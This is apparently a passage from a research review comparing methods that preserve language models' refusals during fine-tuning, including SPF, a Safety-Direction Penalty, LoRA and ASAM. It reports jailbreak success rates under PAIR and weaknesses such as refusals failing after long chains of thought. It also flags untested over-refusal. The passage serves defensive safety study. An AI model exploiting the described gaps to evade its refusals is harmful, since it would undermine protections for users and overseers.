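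SPF also made the models safer than they were before training, although it only removes parts of updates and never trains on the refusal. Zhang, Ma and colleagues explain that some ordinary updates strengthen refusal, and SPF keeps these while blocking those that weaken it. That is plausible, but the models might also have started refusing too much. After SQL training with SPF, Qwen's ASR under the PAIR jailbreak was 6.4%, compared with 50.2% for the starting model. An improvement this large should be checked with an over-refusal test, but the researchers did not report one.

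These results support the idea that gradient conflict contributes to the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues found that removing the most conflicting examples before training did not prevent this loss. But SPF checks for conflict at every update, so it can also block small conflicts from ordinary examples.

The experiments support SPF better than its mathematical guarantee does. The guarantee assumes simple gradient descent and the removal of the whole safety gradient. In the experiments, SPF removed only the gradient's main directions, and the AdamW optimiser then rescaled the updates, which could bring back some of the conflict with safety.

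Zhang, Ma and colleagues did not test SPF on long reasoning traces. GSM8K solutions are short, and SQL answers contain only a query. Their safety example also contains an immediate refusal, so SPF might protect immediate refusals without protecting those that follow a long chain of thought. The protected 7B model trained by Zhu and colleagues had this weakness. Adding a safety example with a chain of thought would be a simple test of whether SPF can avoid it.

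### Which method would suit a developer?

The methods differ in how much safety material they need, how much they add to the cost of training, and what they leave unprotected.

| Method | Safety material | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Direction Penalty | 520 harmful requests with paired replies, plus more to choose the layers | 20 GPU-hours instead of 15 for the 7B model, plus an unprotected run and about 2 hours of analysis | Answers after a chain of thought in the 7B model; loops in the 3B |
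| LoRA | None | None; usually cheaper than training all the weights | Larger datasets and reasoning traces |
| ASAM | None | An extra gradient calculation at each update | Larger datasets, and Llama even with 100 examples |
| SPF | One harmful request and its refusal | 1.61 GPU-hours instead of 1.26 in one test | Untested on long reasoning traces and over-refusal |

None of these methods adds computation when the trained model answers, whereas steering its hidden states during generation does. They can also be combined, and the Safety-Direction Penalty already uses LoRA.

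Mixing safety examples into the training data remains a strong alternative, since 50 of them kept a student refusing plain harmful requests while it trained on 1,000 long traces. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared SPF with mixing in 1,000 safety examples, using mathematics data that also contained 100 harmful examples. The ASR was 0.0% with SPF and 29.4% with the safety examples. The comparison tested resistance to deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show which method works better when the traces are harmless.

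Methods that preserve refusal are also much less useful if the starting model rarely refuses. Five of DeepSeek's six original students started from pretrained-only models, so keeping them close to their starting point would have preserved little safety. A developer starting from such a model would still need to teach it to refuse.
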